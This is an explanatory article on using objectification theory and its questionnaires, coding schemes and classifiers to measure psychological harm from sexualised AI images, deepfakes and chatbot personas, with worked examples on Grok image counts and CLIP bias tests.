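# Objectification theory as a way to measure psychological harm from sexualised AI images and personas

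## What objectification theory says and which AI systems it is applied to

Objectification theory is a social psychology theory about how people, chiefly women and girls, are affected by living among others who treat them as bodies. The psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Tomi-Ann Roberts published it in 1997. It holds that a girl whom others constantly look at and judge by her appearance learns to look at herself in the same way. According to the theory, watching herself this way causes shame and anxiety and uses up her attention, and over the years it raises her risk of depression, eating disorders and sexual dysfunction.

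Researchers now cite the theory when they discuss AI systems that fabricate sexual images of real people, generate invented women on request, or present sexualised chatbot characters. The theory is appealing because it names the steps between exposure to objectification and illness, and psychologists have questionnaires for several of those steps, so the harm could in principle be measured. But Fredrickson and Roberts had catcalls and beauty magazines in mind, and it is not obvious that their account applies to a woman whose face a stranger has put into a pornographic video, let alone to someone flirting with a chatbot.

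Sexual objectification means treating a person as a body, or as body parts, for the use or pleasure of others. It is easily confused with sexualisation, which means giving an image, a person or a character sexual content or emphasis. Sexualisation may or may not objectify anyone.

### The chain from being looked at to illness

Objectification theory takes as given a culture in which people routinely objectify women. It tries to explain how this affects the individual, not why societies do it (Calogero, 2012, *Objectification theory, self-objectification, and body image*). Women are exposed to objectification through encounters with other people, from leering, whistling and sexual remarks to harassment and rape. Calogero's list of these encounters already includes photographing women's bodies with a phone. Women are also exposed through media that dwell on their bodies and body parts, such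 as advertisements, music videos, video games and pornography. Much of this exposure consists of being looked at. The objectifying gaze is the visual inspection of a person as a body, and it can affect a woman even when she only imagines or expects it.

The central claim of *Objectification Theory* (Fredrickson and Roberts, 1997) is that such experiences lead girls and women to adopt an observer's view of their bodies as their main view of themselves. Psychologists call this self-objectification. A woman who self-objectifies thinks more about how she looks than about how she feels or what she can do. Calogero distinguishes this from vanity and from dissatisfaction with one's body, so a woman could like how she looks and still self-objectify. Calogero describes self-objectification as a strategy, since people who expect to be treated according to their looks benefit from anticipating what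 others will see.

The outside view may be brief or lasting. A woman who catches a man staring at her breasts will probably see herself through his eyes for a while, a temporary rise that psychologists call state self-objectification. Some women take the outside view nearly all the time, even in private, and this lasting tendency is usually called trait self-objectification. Moradi and Huang (2008), in *Objectification Theory and Psychology of Women*, a review of the theory's first decade, object to the word "trait" because it suggests something inborn and fixed, whereas the theory attributes the habit to the way others keep treating women. Later researchers have mostly kept the word.

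Self-objectification appears in behaviour as body surveillance, the habitual checking of how one's body looks to others. Fredrickson and Roberts trace four kinds of experience to it. A woman feels body shame when she measures herself against a standard of appearance and finds that she falls short. She feels anxious about when and how people will judge her looks, and about her safety, since sexual attention can turn into assault. She has fewer spells of flow, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a rewarding activity, because part of her attention is always on her appearance. She also becomes less aware of her body's internal states, including hunger, fullness, tiredness and sexual arousal.

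Depression, eating disorders and sexual dysfunction stand at the end of the chain, and Calogero describes a somewhat different route to each. Shame and anxiety about the body are hard to relieve, and a woman who also loses pleasurable activities and feels helpless about how others treat her is at greater risk of depression. During sex, self-watching draws attention away from arousal and so interferes with orgasm. Eating disorders follow from shame, which gives a motive for controlling one's weight, and from a sense of powerlessness over how others treat one's body. Written out in full, the chain is:

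sexual objectification → self-objectification → body surveillance → shame, anxiety, less flow, weaker bodily awareness → depression, eating disorders, sexual dysfunction

The evidence for these links is stronger for shame than for bodily awareness. Calogero also mentions that severe forms of objectification, such as sexual harassment and assault, may raise the risk of depression directly, without changing how a woman sees her own body. The diagram leaves out this direct link. Studies that apply the theory to sexual abuse by means of AI need to account for it, because a questionnaire about self-watching would not detect harm that occurs this way.

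### Accumulated experience

Fredrickson and Roberts set out to explain why some mental health problems are more common in women than in men, and why the risk changes with age. According to Calogero's summary, women are about twice as likely as men to be depressed and make up about 90 per cent of people with eating disorders. They also report more sexual dysfunction. These risks grow in early adolescence and ease in late middle age, roughly when women enter and leave what Fredrickson and Roberts called "the objectification limelight".

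Objectification theory is about harm that builds up over years of exposure. *The sources and consequences of sexual objectification*, a review of the field by Ward, Daniels and colleagues, cites a sample of Australian women who reported being objectified by other people 3.7 times a week, or about 190 times a year. At that rate, the total harm can matter even if no single whistle or stare does much damage.

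Laboratory experiments therefore test only part of the theory, as *Experimental Studies on State Self-Objectification* (Kahalon, Shnabel and Becker, 2018) argues. Its example is two studies in which students tried on either swimwear or a sweater and then took a mathematics test. In the original study, the swimsuit lowered women's scores but not men's, and the researchers took this as a sign that the effect was particular to women. When a later team replaced the men's swimming trunks with revealing Speedos, the men's scores fell too, which shows that men can also react to an objectifying situation. Kahalon and colleagues do not think this refutes the theory, because men rarely find themselves in such situations outside the laboratory, and for women the small effects add up.

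By the same reasoning, a fabricated sexual image fits the theory poorly, because making it is a single event, perhaps the only one of its kind in the person's life. The theory predicts lasting harm only if the experience becomes chronic, for instance because the image keeps resurfacing or because she now assumes that anyone she meets may have seen it.

### Objectified body consciousness

Much of the measurement in this field comes from researchers other than Fredrickson and Roberts. In 1996, a year before their paper, the psychologists Nita McKinley and Janet Hyde published a scale for what they called objectified body consciousness. Ward and colleagues describe the two proposals as independent and contemporaneous. Objectified body consciousness has three components. Body surveillance and body shame are also links in the 1997 chain. The third component, which is not in the chain, is a set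 of beliefs about control, namely that with enough effort one can make one's body look as it should.

Because surveillance overlaps with self-objectification, researchers testing objectification theory adopted McKinley and Hyde's surveillance questions as a standard measure of it. Noll and Fredrickson's 1998 questionnaire instead compares how much importance people give to their body's appearance and to its competence. Moradi and Huang report that when a study includes both instruments, surveillance typically predicts the outcomes and the 1998 questionnaire adds nothing. So a paper that reports a finding about "self-objectification" has often measured how much people check their appearance, which is narrower than seeing oneself as an object.

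The two frameworks also relate surveillance and shame differently. McKinley and Hyde treat them as related sides of one construct, while Fredrickson and Roberts hold that surveillance produces shame. Moradi and Huang criticise a Canadian study for merging the two into a single score, because nobody can then tell whether one led to the other. An evaluator who merged them would likewise be unable to tell how far along the causal chain an AI system has pushed someone.

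### Earlier uses in writing on AI harm

Writers on AI have used the theory mainly to explain harm. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) sorts the harms of realistic AI images of identifiable people into seven categories. It cites Fredrickson and Roberts once, under sexual harms, after discussing research which found that the image generator Stable Diffusion sexualises women more than men. The paper suggests that such a bias could indirectly worsen shame and anxiety by spreading objectification through society. This claim concerns everyone who lives among such images. To describe harm to the person depicted, the paper uses other concepts, including sexual privacy, reputation and abuse.

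In a guide to analysing online discussions of deepfake pornography, Döring and Le (2026) list objectification theory with three others, on gender roles, sexual scripts and social dominance, that together help explain why men more often make and watch this material and why the women in it suffer more. (A sexualised deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person that someone has fabricated or altered digitally, usually with AI.) Their method classifies each poster as a perpetrator, victim or bystander. Two trained coders agreed closely on these roles, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between .89 and 1.00, but the roles do not measure surveillance or shame. To explain why women bear the heavier burden, Döring and Le point to sexual double standards, under which a woman can lose her reputation and her place among other people because of a fake image. This loss does not depend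 on her looking at herself from outside.

*When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a systematic review of people's AI-enhanced pictures of themselves, comes closer to using objectification theory for measurement because it is about appearance anxiety, one of the links in the theory's chain. But it also draws on social comparison theory, the idea that people evaluate themselves by comparing themselves with others.

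### The people an AI system may affect

These authors have different people in mind, and the differences matter for measurement. At least four groups come into question.

The depicted person is a real person whose likeness appears in an AI-made or AI-altered image. Döring and Le quote a post from someone who found that a child had put a deepfake pornographic video with the poster's face on the message board 4chan. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) mentions another case, in which men on X used the chatbot Grok to sexualise pictures of women and girls. Döring and Le also include the pornography performer whose body appears in the video under somebody else's face, whom most accounts leave out. She has not consented either, and replacing her face literally reduces her to a body.

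The viewer sees a sexualised AI image of another person or of someone invented. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that the most popular adapters, small add-ons that tailor an image generator to a particular face, body or style, often present women in fragments, emphasising particular body parts. A teenager who scrolls past such pictures is a viewer, and she may not know that the woman in them does not exist. Viewers probably far outnumber the people depicted. In surveys that Döring and Le cite, 2.2 per cent of respondents across ten countries had been victims of AI-generated intimate images, while 18 per cent of adults across three countries had viewed AI-made sexual abuse material.

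Some people also use AI tools to alter their own image. A woman might make a smoother, slimmer version of herself, post it, and then feel disappointed when she looks in the mirror. Even if no one else has objectified her, she has created an outside view of her own body that she can compare herself with whenever she likes.

The last group is users who talk with a persona, a character presented by an AI system. A man might exchange sexual messages every evening with a companion chatbot that has a drawn body and never refuses him. Döring and Le's three roles do not cover him, because no real person appears in the exchange. It is also unclear whether the object would be the persona, the user himself, or the women he meets afterwards.

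The chain that Fredrickson and Roberts described may not run in all four groups. It plausibly does for girls and women who view sexualised images, since the original theory included media exposure. The effects on male viewers may fall outside it. Ward and colleagues separate the consequences of seeing women as sexual objects, such as sexist attitudes and aggression, from the consequences of seeing oneself as one, and only the latter belong to the 1997 chain. People who alter their own image seem to enter the chain partway along, at the observer's view. The depicted person has clearly been objectified, but much of the damage may reach her through the short cut or through what other people do after seeing the image. For chatbot users, even the starting point is uncertain. If the chain runs in only some of these groups, a study that asks everyone the same body surveillance questions will find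 little harm in the others, whether or not there is any.

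## Deciding whether an image or persona is sexually objectifying

Researchers who want to know how sexualised AI output affects people must first decide which output counts as objectifying. If they label many ordinary beach photographs as objectifying, and then compare women who see many "objectifying" images with women who see few, any effect on body surveillance will probably look smaller than it is. Labelling is difficult because sexual content, objectification and lack of consent often occur together.

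### Sexual content, objectification and consent

Sexualisation, objectification and consent can each be present or absent, and all eight combinations are possible:

| Sexualised? | Objectifying? | Consent? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A stranger has a chatbot strip the clothes from a woman's holiday photograph |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A model poses for a lingerie advertisement that crops out her head |
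| Yes | No | No | A fan generates a tender love scene between two actors without asking them |
| Yes | No | Yes | A couple make an erotic picture of themselves, for themselves |
| No | Yes | No | A man secretly photographs a clothed woman on a train so that others can rate her body |
| No | Yes | Yes | A clothed woman sends her picture to a website where visitors score her body |
| No | No | No | Someone fakes a video of a politician giving a speech |
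| No | No | Yes | An employee uses an AI tool to tidy up her staff portrait |

For an invented woman or a chatbot character the consent column stays blank, unless the designers based her on somebody.

Psychologists have not settled how to distinguish sexualisation from objectification. According to Ward and colleagues, psychologists agree that objectification denies a person's mind and personhood, but they define "sexualised" differently. Some call an image sexualised if it values a person for her sexual appeal, others if she is undressed. Two papers may use different words for similar photographs of a woman in a bikini.

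The love scene is the most debatable row. The picture may show both actors as people with feelings, but the fan who made it ignored their wishes, which can itself count as objectification. The secret photograph raises the same difficulty. *Objectification: A 21st Century Reassessment* describes Reddit forums for "creepshots", photographs taken of women without their knowledge. At their height, the forums drew millions of page views a month. A coder who saw only the photograph might find nothing wrong with it. A study therefore has to specify whether its coders judge the picture or the act of making and sharing it, and ideally it records both.

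Coders may also disagree about what is sexual. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, gives the example of an AI edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. Many coders would see the result as an ordinary portrait, but the woman might regard it as an intimate image.

### Ten features of objectification as coding questions

In a 1995 article the philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed seven ways of treating a person as a thing. Rae Langton later added the last three features below, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* sets out alongside Nussbaum's. A coder can answer a question about each feature, with "yes" counting towards objectification:

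| Feature | Question about an image | Question about a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality: treating someone as a tool for one's own purposes | Does the picture present her only as a means to arousal or ridicule? | Does the character have no purpose except to satisfy the user? |
| Denial of autonomy: denying her right to decide for herself | Does the scene, or the edit itself, override her choices? | Is the character unable to refuse? |
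| Inertness: treating her as lacking agency | Does she pose passively while others act or look? | Does the character never start anything herself? |
| Fungibility: treating her as interchangeable | Could any similar body replace hers without changing the point of the picture? | Can the user swap her for another body and carry on as before? |
| Violability: ignoring her bodily integrity | Does the picture present her body as open to exposure, soiling or injury? | Does the character accept injury or degradation as normal? |
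| Ownership: treating her as property | Does the picture or its caption offer her for trade? | Does the app describe the character as belonging to the user? |
| Denial of subjectivity: ignoring her experiences and feelings | Does the picture leave out her feelings, or give her ones that suit the viewer? | Do the character's feelings only ever mirror the user's wishes? |
| Reduction to body: identifying her with her body or body parts | Does the frame cut off her face or dwell on sexual body parts? | Does the conversation keep returning to the character's body? |
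| Reduction to appearance: treating her mainly in terms of how she looks | Do her looks crowd out everything else about her? | Does the profile describe her looks and little else? |
| Silencing: treating her as unable to speak | Does the picture gag her, or put words in her mouth? | Does the system override the character's objections? |

The persona questions describe how designers present a character, and leave open whether a character can itself be wronged.

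None of these features is necessarily sexual, so a coder should score sexual content separately. Ward and colleagues point out, for example, that parents may deny young children autonomy. They also note that psychologists have used reduction to body much more than fungibility. Fungibility deserves more attention with image generators, because a user can replace one invented woman with another in seconds.

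A coder cannot answer some of the questions from the output alone. The picture shows whether a face has been cropped out, but the coder needs the prompt, the original photograph or the woman's own account to tell whether an edit overrode her choices. The New York Times report *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) quotes one such account, from a woman who replied to a sexualised image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission".

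Neither philosopher's list has a cut-off score. Adding up the answers would also hide important differences, because a picture can focus on a woman's body and still show her as someone with feelings and plans. It is safer for a study to report the ten answers separately and decide in advance which ones count as objectifying.

### Human coders and standard pictures

In human coding, two or more people independently answer the same questions about the same sample, and the researchers then calculate how far they agree. A common statistic for this is kappa:

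κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If coders agree on reduction to body but not on fungibility, the researchers can reword the fungibility question or drop it.

Coders also benefit from practising on standard pictures, but for a long time none existed. In *The Sexual OBjectification and EMotion database*, Ruzzante, Monachesi and colleagues (2021) report that earlier researchers each found their own. One team used photographs of famous women in revealing clothes, while another took objectifying pictures from women's magazines and painted clothes onto the models for comparison. The choice of pictures could affect results. A well-known experiment suggested that people process pictures of sexualised women piece by piece, as they do objects, but critics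 noticed that the women's postures were less symmetrical than the men's. Later studies with other pictures reproduced the effect.

Ruzzante and colleagues photographed ten white professional models from the waist up in a black jumper and in a black bra, with the same expressions and two hairstyles. They asked 134 people to rate the 280 pictures on seven-point scales. The average rating for how objectified the woman was rose from 2.45 in the jumper to 4.68 in the bra. Ratings of sexiness rose much less, from 3.55 to 4.01, and attractiveness hardly changed. Ordinary viewers thus seem to distinguish being objectified from being sexy. But the objectified pictures differed from the others only in clothing, so coders who trained on this set alone could learn to equate undress with objectification. The set also contains no men.

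### Nudity classifiers

Large audits can involve millions of pictures, too many to code by hand, so they use classifiers that label each picture as safe, pornographic or something in between. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification Bias*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to test two early image generators, VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion. They generated 100 images for each prompt, which gave only an age from 12 to 18 and the word "girl" or "boy". The classifier labelled up to 73 per cent of VQGAN-CLIP's images of girls as sexualised (at age 17) and up to 42 per cent of Stable Diffusion's (at 14 and 18). For boys the figure never exceeded 9 per cent.

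For ethical reasons, the researchers inspected only the VQGAN-CLIP images for age 18. Two of them coded these images before seeing the classifier's labels. Of the 100 female images, one rater judged 75 sexualised and the other 88, but the classifier flagged only 47, so it missed at least 28 of the images the first rater flagged and at least 41 of those the second flagged. It also flagged only 3 of the male images, while the raters flagged 9 and 12.

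Wolfe and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of .73 between the classifier and the second rater, which they describe as acceptable. Alpha mainly measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can be high even when one rater is much stricter than the other. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and such a difference in strictness lowers it. Of all 200 images, the second rater flagged 100 and the classifier 50, so they disagreed on at least 50 images and agreed on at most 75 per cent. Chance alone would give 50 per cent agreement. Kappa is thus at most (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50, which researchers usually call moderate. An evaluator who reads only the alpha could easily miss how many sexualised images the classifier failed to count.

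Other classifiers make the opposite mistake. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* warns that such tools mislabel pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men. This affects its own audit of more than 40 million images on the model-sharing site CivitAI, because the audit relies on labels that the site assigns partly by classifier. In a sample of about 40,000 images, 85 per cent of those showing women had a label above "safe for all ages", against 74 per cent of those showing men. Classifier error might explain some of that gap. It is less likely to explain why the share of images with such labels rose from 41 per cent in January 2023 to 80 per cent in December 2024, unless the site changed how it labels them.

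Combining several classifiers catches images that a single one would miss. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, searched a 4chan board where people ask strangers to make sexual images of women they name or picture. A nudity classifier first discarded safe images, and a second tool identified 13,539 of the rest as AI-generated. That tool tends to overlook photographs in which only the clothes are fake, so Cui and colleagues trained another classifier to recognise them, which found 2,363 more. This classifier made no mistakes in validation, but it was built from only 206 images, too few to show that it is nearly perfect. They did not run classifiers on the videos. They checked 200, found that over 98 per cent were AI-made sexual content, and counted all 8,203.

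None of these tools detects a lack of consent. Cui and colleagues reasonably infer it from the board's purpose, but the same inference would fail on CivitAI, where many of the women are invented. Their first filter also discards any edit that humiliates a woman without undressing her.

### Tests of bias inside a model

Researchers can also look for objectification in the associations a model has learned, before it generates anything. Wolfe and colleagues did this with nine versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and that many image generators have used to connect words with pictures. CLIP converts each image and each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well a text fits an image.

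The researchers took 20 photographs of angry women in shirts from Ruzzante and colleagues' set (group X) and 20 of the same women, also angry, in bras (group Y). They wrote 30 phrases such as "a photo of an angry woman" (A) and the same 30 without the word "angry" (B). For each photograph *w*, they calculated how much better the angry phrases fitted:

s(w) = average cosine of w with A − average cosine of w with B

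They then compared the two groups of photographs:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the photographs

A positive *d* means that a model associates anger more strongly with the clothed women. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. When the women showed strong anger, *d* was statistically significant in seven of the nine versions of CLIP, with values from 0.70 to 1.37. For strong sadness, it was significant in five. For happiness, it was significantly positive in two versions and significantly negative in another. A captioning program built on CLIP also used words for the women's emotions less than half as often when they wore bras.

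This test comes closest to measuring denial of subjectivity, one of Nussbaum's features of objectification. But a visible bra also gives the model something else to match with words, which could weaken the link with emotion even if the model has no bias about women's minds. The set contains no men, so the test cannot show whether a man's bare chest would have the same effect. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) examines the wider problem of irrelevant features in test pictures in this kind of research.

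Another test avoids both difficulties by comparing non-sexual photographs of women and men in the same professions. It measured whether phrases such as "person to have sex with", relative to job titles, fitted the women better than the men. The phrases fitted the women significantly better in eight of the nine versions for chief executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists. The largest effect size (*d*) was 1.20.

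These results are now historical, since the models date from 2021 and 2022. Later work has paid more attention to training data, which *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports is a predictor of bias in models of this type. Developers chose training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion using the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores how attractive an image is. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* audits this program using about 1.2 billion captioned images. It measures which words appeared more often than chance would predict in the captions of images scoring at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. "Woman" and "women" were the most over-represented of the identity terms tested, while filtering by score tended to remove images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people.

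The predictor's scores for paintings suggest that it does not simply rate nudity highly. Only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings reached 6.5, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits. A preference for pictures of women is closer to reduction to appearance than to sexualisation, and a nudity classifier would not detect it. Filtering nudity out of the training data also does not guarantee that a model will never produce it. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) obtained nude images from a model whose training set supposedly contained only safe ones.

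### How many sexualised images Grok made

The best-known count of sexualised AI images concerns Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, the social network X let users edit posted images with Grok in one click, and many used this to undress women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates how many sexualised images Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. The Center, a non-profit that studies online hate, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.62 million that Grok made in that time. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them, or 65 per cent, as sexualised. Applying that share to the total gives an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images, or about 190 a minute.

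Because the sample is so large, chance could move the estimate by only about 30,000 images either way. The AI tool adds more uncertainty. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are sexualised with the share of sexualised images that it finds, was 95 per cent. If all its errors were false alarms, the true total would be about 2.7 million, and if all were misses, about 3.3 million. The estimate for children, 23,338, rests on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about 4,500 either way.

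The definition of "sexualized" matters even more. The Center counted any photorealistic person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with imagery of sexual fluids. This covers one of its own examples, a uniformed health worker with white fluid between her legs, but would also cover an invented family in swimsuits on a beach. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that such images made up at least 41 per cent of Grok's output, or 1.8 million in nine days. AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53 per cent of 20,000 images from the week before, and 81 per cent of those people were women, or roughly 43 per cent of all the images. So the counts may differ largely because the Center included men and children.

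None of these totals is a count of non-consensual images. The Center did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so it says it cannot tell who consented or which originals were already sexual. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that describes all 3 million as non-consensual. Many of them probably were. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* reports that a doctoral researcher collected about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters requested non-consensual edits of real women or minors. Applying that share to the 3 million images would not give a sound estimate, because it measures requests and comes from a much smaller collection.

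For a study of psychological harm, the total measures possible exposure. Researchers can't tell from it how many women the images depict, since users may have made dozens from one photograph, or how many people saw each image. Someone studying viewers would need to know how many such images each participant saw, and someone studying the women depicted would have to find them and ask whether they know about the images.

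## Choosing and scoring the questionnaires

To test whether sexualised AI output harms people as objectification theory describes, researchers need a separate measure for each step in the process. Psychologists wrote most existing questionnaires for young women, before AI image generators were in common use. A poorly chosen questionnaire can miss a real change or show a difference that has nothing to do with AI.

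### Ranking the body's attributes

Noll and Fredrickson's Self-Objectification Questionnaire of 1998 measures the central link, self-objectification. Participants rank ten attributes by how much each affects their view of their own body. Five concern appearance and five concern competence. The most important attribute gets 9 and the least important gets 0, with no ties. The score is:

score = sum of appearance ranks − sum of competence ranks

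In the table below, two invented women, Anna and Beth, rank the attributes in the same order. The last two columns show how much each attribute matters to them on a scale from 1 to 11.

| Attribute | Type | Rank (both women) | Anna's rating | Beth's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical attractiveness | Appearance | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Health | Competence | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Weight | Appearance | 7 | 11 | 4 |
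| Sex appeal | Appearance | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Energy level | Competence | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Physical fitness | Competence | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Measurements | Appearance | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Strength | Competence | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Firm or sculpted muscles | Appearance | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Physical coordination | Competence | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Both women score (9 + 7 + 6 + 3 + 1) − (8 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 0) = 26 − 19 = +7. Someone who ranked all five appearance attributes at the top would score 35 − 10 = +25, and someone who ranked them all at the bottom would score −25. The ten ranks always add up to 45, so the score is always odd and can't be zero, which means everyone has to favour one side.

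The ranking doesn't show how much the attributes matter to the participant. Anna cares intensely about every attribute and Beth about none. Lang and Ye (2021), in *Validation of the Chinese Version of the Self-Objectification Beliefs and Behaviors Scale*, object that the format makes participants rank appearance against competence, although people may value both or neither. This is a serious problem for measuring harm. If Beth found a fake nude picture of herself online and gradually became as preoccupied with her body as Anna, her score would still be +7, and a before-and-after study would record no change.

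A newer version asks for ratings from 1 to 11 instead of ranks. Wollast, Coertjens and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Objectification, Body Surveillance, and Body Shame Across Countries*, score it by subtracting the average competence rating from the average appearance rating. This still gives Anna (10.4 − 9.8) and Beth (3.4 − 2.8) the same score of 0.6. Bachner-Melman, Lev-Ari and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Objectification, Disordered Eating and Sexual Orientation in Men*, average all ten ratings instead, which would give Anna 10.1 and Beth 3.1. But this average also counts concern about health and coordination as self-objectification. The gay men in their Israeli sample scored higher than the heterosexual men, possibly because their bodies mattered more to them in every respect. Reporting the appearance and competence averages separately is better.

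The ranking version also has practical drawbacks. Some participants fill it in wrongly, and researchers have to discard their answers. Scorers can make mistakes too. Numbering the ranks from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 9 doesn't change the score, because it adds 5 to both sums, but reversing their direction changes its sign. *Women's Online Experiences of Sexual Objectification* (Cary, 2023) describes rank 1 as the most important in its methods chapter, but in the appendix questionnaire participants write 10 for the most important attribute. Scoring those answers by the methods chapter would turn a score of +7 into −7.

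### Rating statements about oneself

McKinley and Hyde's body surveillance scale measures how much people check their appearance. Participants rate eight statements, such as "During the day, I think about how I look many times", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreeing with six of the statements, such as "I rarely think about how I look", indicates less checking, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 8 before averaging all eight.

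Their body shame scale has the same format and measures a later link. It is narrower than its name suggests, because six of its eight statements mention weight, size or exercise. These statements therefore also overlap with questions about eating disorders. A woman may be deeply ashamed that her colleagues have seen a fake nude picture of her, even though the body in it may not resemble hers. If she doesn't worry about her weight, she could easily get a low score for body shame.

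Lindner and Tantleff-Dunn's 2017 Self-Objectification Beliefs and Behaviors Scale has fourteen statements, which participants rate from 1 to 5. Seven measure whether participants view their own bodies as an observer would, such as "I often think about how my body must look to others". The other seven measure whether they treat their bodies as representing their whole selves, such as "My body is what gives me value to other people". The surveillance scale has no statements like these last seven. This could matter for depicted people, because a woman might check her looks no more than before and still conclude that others value her only as a body.

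The evidence that the 2017 scale works better than the older ones is modest. In Lang and Ye's study of 331 Chinese women students, a scale comparing the importance of appearance and competence explained 16 per cent of the variation in body shame. Adding the surveillance scale explained another 5 per cent, and adding the 2017 scale another 3. *Measuring self-objectification in cisgender heterosexual women and men* (Hu, Wood and Buckland, 2025) found that, in British samples, the 2017 scale improved on the older two in predicting who exercised to look attractive, but not in predicting who exercised to control weight or improve muscle tone.

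The scales are also less interchangeable than you would expect from their names. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. The ranking questionnaire and the surveillance scale correlated at .59 among Cary's American students, which means they shared about 35 per cent of their variation. In Ma and Loughnan (2019), *Class and objectification*, the correlation among 198 British women who were not students was .45, a shared variation of 20 per cent. Wollast and colleagues found a correlation of only .15 in Israel, which is about 2 per cent. Researchers should therefore choose their main measure before they collect data, because otherwise they could report whichever one shows an effect. *Love Through a Distorted Lens* used both the ranking questionnaire and the 2017 scale, in random order, to check whether its results depended on the choice.

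Comparisons with published averages can also mislead. Average surveillance was 4.97 among Cary's students and 4.29 among the British women, whose average age was 39. If researchers surveyed American students who see many AI images and compared them with the British average, they might find a difference of about 0.7 points that had nothing to do with AI. They therefore need a comparison group of similar people.

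### Lasting habits and passing states

A scale's internal consistency is how closely the answers to its questions correlate. Psychologists measure it with Cronbach's alpha or McDonald's omega and usually want at least .70. In the studies above, the values for surveillance range from .77 to .89 and those for the 2017 scale from .84 to .92. The values for body shame are above .80 everywhere except Thailand, where the value is .57. Internal consistency can't be calculated for the ranking questionnaire, because each rank depends on the others.

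Another test is whether people get similar scores when they answer again later. Lang and Ye gave 76 women the Chinese version of the 2017 scale twice, two weeks apart. The two sets of scores agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of .86, where 1 is perfect agreement. Hu and colleagues found values above .64 for all three measures of self-objectification in women and men.

Even good agreement leaves a lot of noise in one person's score. The standard deviation in the Chinese sample was 0.62, so the typical error of a single score is:

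0.62 × √(1 − 0.86) ≈ 0.23

To be 95 per cent confident that one woman had really changed, an evaluator would need to see a difference of 1.96 × √2 × 0.23, or about 0.64 points, which is equivalent to moving one step on nine of the fourteen statements. Much smaller changes can show up in the average of a large group, because individual errors tend to cancel out. The scales are therefore better suited to studying groups than to deciding, in a lawsuit for example, whether an image changed a particular woman.

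They also ask about lasting habits, so they may miss an effect that fades within an hour. For such effects, researchers use measures of state self-objectification, as in the original swimsuit experiment. According to W. W. Norton's *Consequences of Self-Objectification*, participants first evaluated a unisex cologne, which hid the purpose of the study, and then wore a swimsuit or sweater for 15 minutes in a room with a full-length mirror. To see whether the clothes changed how participants thought of themselves, the researchers asked them to complete up to twenty sentences beginning "I am", and coders counted how many concerned the shape or size of the body. If women write an average of six such sentences after seeing sexualised AI images and three after seeing landscapes, the images have probably drawn their attention to their bodies. The task does not mention bodies, so participants are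 less likely to guess what the researchers expect. But coding the sentences takes time, and coders can disagree.

A quicker option is a three-item scale, which *Would victims blame victims?* used after asking participants to imagine an encounter. One item is "I felt as though I am more of a body than a person". The study asked separately whether participants felt objectified, and research on AI should do the same. A woman who finds a fake image of herself may be certain that someone has objectified her and still not see herself as a body. In that case, the theory's first step, from being objectified to objectifying oneself, has not happened, so any distress she feels has another explanation.

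State measures suit experiments in which people look at images or talk to a chatbot for a few minutes. They are much less useful in a survey of women who discovered fake images of themselves a year ago, because the answers would mostly reflect how the women felt on the day of the survey. Researchers could instead give these women a trait scale several times over some months. They could also send questions to the women's phones several times a day to find out whether thoughts of the image keep returning.

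### Comparing groups

Even a reliable scale may lack measurement invariance, which means measuring the same thing in the same way in each group. For example, some of the Belgian women whom Wollast and colleagues surveyed were unhappy with their bodies but found "shame" too strong a word. They would score lower than British women who felt equally bad but did not mind the word.

Researchers test for invariance in three steps. They first check whether the same questions belong together in every group (configural invariance), then whether each question is equally closely tied to the underlying trait in every group (metric invariance). Finally, they check whether people with the same level of the trait give the same average answer to each question, whichever group they belong to (scalar invariance). Researchers can safely compare group averages only if the scale passes this last step. If it fails,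 they can exempt some questions from the requirement, which is called partial scalar invariance.

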